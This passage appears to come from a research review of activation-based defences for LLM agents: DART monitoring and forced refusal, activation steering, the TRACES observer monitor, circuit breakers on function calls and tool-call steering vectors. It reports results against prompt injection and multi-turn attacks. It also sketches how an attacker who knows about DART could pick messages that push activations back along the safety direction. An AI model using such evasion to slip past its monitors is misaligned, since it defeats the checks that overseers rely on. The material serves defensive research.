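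| Model | No intervention | Reminder | Result withheld | Forced refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% / 31% | 29% / 37% | 0% / 29% | 0% / 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% / 43% | 0% / 50% | 3% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45% / 57% | 5% / 45% | 5% / 24% | 0% / 12% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 71% / 60% | 26% / 60% | 9% / 43% | 0% / 14% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 33% / 62% | 10% / 71% | 5% / 71% | 0% / 24% |
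| Qwen3-32B | 62% / 45% | 0% / 38% | 3% / 28% | 0% / 12% |

Withholding the result worked more consistently than the reminder, but usually left more tasks unfinished. Withholding makes sense when an honest user's agent reads a malicious document. When the user is the attacker, withholding one message leaves the attacker's other messages in place, and the agent may still complete the harmful task.

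When the user is malicious, a forced refusal may be the best response. In a small test on MT-AgentRisk, DART's developers raised the threshold to the highest score of any harmless calibration run. Forced refusal then lowered the ASR to 0% on all six models without reducing the number of harmless runs that finished normally. Every result is a multiple of 10%, which suggests only about ten runs per group. The developers report that forced refusals interfered with far more legitimate work at the usual threshold.

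Persistent attackers could be another problem. The published algorithm adds at most one reminder per run, and neither benchmark had a live attacker who could argue with the agent after a refusal. In the STAC tests, two more attempts removed most of the benefit of one written defence. A reminder is also written text, so repeated attempts could weaken it in the same way.

### Why DART doesn't steer

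DART already has a direction in activation space, so its developers could have subtracted that direction instead of writing a reminder. They tested this on Qwen3-14B, using 37 AgentDojo runs in which the model had obeyed a planted instruction. The edit was

h′ = h − α(h · u − μ)u

where μ is the average position of harmless activations along u. If h · u = 10 and μ = 2, then α = 1 moves the activation back to the harmless average, at 2. Setting α = 2 moves it to −6, as far below the average as it had been above.

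An intervention counted as successful if the model dropped the attacker's action and carried on with the user's task. At a layer halfway through the model, steering with strength α = 2 succeeded in 68% of cases, compared with 52% for a one-line reminder. But the success rate depended heavily on the layer and the strength. It averaged 43% over the three middle layers tested and 5% over the other three. With α at 1 or below, it was no higher than 16% at any layer.

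DART's developers chose the reminder over steering mainly for practical reasons. They had a procedure for setting the detection threshold, but none for choosing the steering layer and strength. An edit to the activations also leaves no trace in the transcript, so a later reviewer couldn't see that the defence had intervened or which segment had triggered it. The developers also note that a direction can separate two groups of examples without controlling the behaviour that distinguishes them.

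This doesn't show that steering is less effective than the reminder, and on one model steering with a well-chosen setting worked better. The test used single planted instructions, so it doesn't show how steering would perform against a user who spreads a harmful task over several turns.

### Unfamiliar attacks and accidents

DART's developers fitted separate directions for MT-AgentRisk and ASEval and didn't report testing either direction on the other benchmark. It's therefore unclear how well a direction learned from one kind of multi-turn attack protects against another. They did test transfer within AgentDojo, which has separate sets of tasks for office work, banking, messaging and travel. A direction fitted on three sets separated harmful from harmless segments in the fourth with an average AUROC of 0.925.

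However, a monitor can transfer well because it detects something other than harmfulness. On Qwen3-8B, the developers inserted harmless instructions using the same wrapper as the malicious ones. The monitor flagged 98% of them, compared with 100% of the malicious instructions and none of the long harmless passages without an instruction. In this test, it was mostly detecting instructions in an unusual place. Agents often read instructions they should follow, such as installation steps, and a monitor like this might flag them.

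The activations did contain some information about harm. When the wrapper stayed the same and only the goal changed, a direction fitted for that comparison separated malicious from harmless goals with an average AUROC of 0.97. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when the harmless goals also required the agent to take some outside action.

DART was much weaker at detecting unsafe tool calls that the agent chose without an attacker planting an instruction or splitting up a task. On Agent-SafetyBench, which tests for such calls, its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.71 for the more capable models and near chance for the weakest. A more complex classifier that read several layers did no better. Unsafe calls may look like ordinary ones in the activations, which would leave such a monitor little to detect.

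The preprint doesn't report any attack designed with knowledge of DART. An attacker who knew about DART could try to find messages that move the activation back along the safety direction between the harmful steps. Padding the conversation with ordinary tasks should help the attacker less, because denoising makes harmless segments score close to zero on average. Both attacks would be fairly easy to test, since all six models have open weights.

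### TRACES: reading another model's activations

DART needs access to the agent's activations. *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the agent's trajectory to a separate observer model and reads the observer's activations, so it can monitor an agent built on a closed model if the operator has the full trajectory. However, the operator has to run a second model, and the observer can't detect anything present only in the agent's own activations. TRACES is unrelated to the two methods called TRACE.

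At each step, a small network compares the observer's activation with a learned bank of patterns. One such pattern might be a tool repeatedly returning something other than what the agent requested. A recurrent network then receives the comparisons, along with the change since the previous step, and estimates

q_t = P(the whole run will be unsafe | the first t steps)

The training data has one label for each run, with no mark on the step where the danger began. For safe runs, training pushes every estimate down. For unsafe runs, it gives little weight to early steps and more to later ones. It also compares the raw scores ℓ at an earlier and a later step:

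L = max(0, m − ℓ_late + ℓ_early)

With a margin m of 1, an early score of 0.5 and a later score of 0.8 give a loss of 0.7. The loss falls to 0 once the later score reaches 1.5. Training on this loss pushes the estimated risk up over the course of an unsafe run. This suits an attack that builds up slowly, but it seems less suitable for an agent that does something dangerous immediately and then continues normally.

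The next table compares two versions of TRACES with two text-based monitors on ATBench, a set of labelled agent trajectories. The text-based monitors are AgentDoG, a model trained to check agents, and GPT-5.2, which was prompted to judge the runs. The false-positive rates follow from the published accuracy and recall. The last column measures how well the scores separate safe from unsafe runs before the runs finish. A monitor that flags everything scores 50.

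| Monitor | Unsafe runs flagged | False positives | Unsafe runs flagged before the end | Early separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 76% | 54.5% | 55.0 |
| AgentDoG, Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 9% | 54.5% | 62.9 |
| TRACES, Qwen3-4B | 93.9% | 28% | 47.5% | 82.2 |
| TRACES, Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9% | 21% | 41.4% | 77.9 |

TRACES ranked unfinished runs better than either rival and flagged more of the unsafe runs by the end. But it also flagged more than twice as many safe runs as AgentDoG, and it gave an early warning in fewer than half of the unsafe runs. A different threshold might give more early warnings but also more false alarms. On a second benchmark, ASSEBench, it gave an early warning in 32% to 62% of unsafe runs, depending on the part of the benchmark.

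A warning counts as early here if it comes before the run ends, even if the harm has already happened. The results therefore don't measure how often TRACES would give an operator time to prevent harm. The comparison also scores existing trajectories, so it doesn't test how an agent or an attacker would respond to an intervention.

### An early test of circuit breakers on function calls

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on tool use in 2024. A model requests a tool by writing structured text called a function call. The team added examples of harmful and harmless function calls to the training data, then retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to change its activations on the harmful ones.

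The test set had 100 requests for harmful actions, including fraud, harassment and computer crime. The model could call functions to do things such as send messages and open web pages. In one condition it could decide whether to make a call, and in the other the software forced its reply to begin with a function's name, which makes refusing harder. Circuit breakers reduced compliance in both conditions. When a call was forced, compliance fell by 84% and 83% relative to the baselines. The model's score on an ordinary function-calling benchmark stayed about the same.

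This shows that activation-based training can reduce harmful tool calls, even when the model can't open with a refusal. But the requests stated their harmful aim directly. In a multi-turn attack, the harmful call may look just like a legitimate one. Circuit breakers have also given much less protection against Crescendo than against single prompts, so there is little reason to expect the 84% reduction to hold in a long agent run.

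### Steering whether a model calls a tool

Several studies have steered tool calls by adding vectors to a model's activations at inference time. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, compared pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to write a function but answered in text when asked to discuss it. The researchers averaged the difference in activations over 300 pairs to get a tool-call vector. Adding this vector to the activations for new "discuss" requests made the model start a tool call every time, and subtracting it from the activations for the "write" requests stopped every call.

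The effect was weaker in longer conversations. In customer-service runs with 16 to 43 tools and more than 5,000 tokens of context, subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, so an emergency stop based on it would have let nearly two-thirds through. Adding the vector produced calls in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the vector does influence whether the model calls a tool.

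The tool-call vector also doesn't distinguish harmful calls from useful ones, so steering can suppress both. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026), steering reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average number of tool calls on mathematics questions from 1.93 to 0.35, while accuracy fell only from 51.0% to 48.3%. On questions that needed up-to-date information, it reduced the average from 2.05 to 1.50, and accuracy fell from 56% to 45%. The vectors for different tools had little in common, so a defender might need a separate vector for each tool.

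*ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to control whether steering encourages or suppresses tool calls. The probe estimates the probability that the task needs a tool. The method adds a steering vector when this probability is high, subtracts it when it is low, and does nothing in between. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this reduced unnecessary tool calls from 15% to 5% and raised F1, a score that penalises both missed and unnecessary calls, from 0.18 to 0.50. But the probe doesn't measure whether the task is harmful, and a harmful task may need a tool as much as a legitimate one does.

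Stopping a wrong action also doesn't guarantee that the agent will choose the right one. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) had models choose between calling a tool, asking for more information, answering directly and declining. Qwen3-8B made the same kind of mistake in 87 cases, and their method detected and steered 72 of these. The model changed its decision in 52 cases, but only 38 of the changes led to the right option, while the other 14 led to a different mistake.

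Steering can also damage correct decisions. On Phi-3.5-mini, Li and Li's method increased the number of correct decisions by 55 overall, but it turned 52 of the 93 correct decisions it was applied to into wrong ones. A safety test that reported only the number of harmful calls prevented could hide similar damage, such as an agent that no longer warns the user or finishes a necessary backup.

These experiments show that activations influence when a model uses tools. They don't show that steering can make an agent safe, because safety depends on what a call does and what happened before it. In the earlier office-agent example, two ordinary calls together exposed the staff records. Steering with a general tool-use vector could block both calls or allow both, but it could not detect the harmful combination.

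No published study appears to have tested refusal steering or an SAE-based defence against multi-turn attacks on agents. Researchers have used SAEs to study tool decisions and to monitor agents for risk, as Li and Li note, but the main SAE defences against jailbreaks come from work on chatbots. Assogba and colleagues, for example, divide jailbreaks into those that place a request inside a template and those that rewrite it, which leaves out attacks that build up over a conversation. A useful first experiment would test refusal steering or SAE clamping against a live attacker such as the one in STAC, and count the agent's completed harmful tool calls rather than its written refusals.
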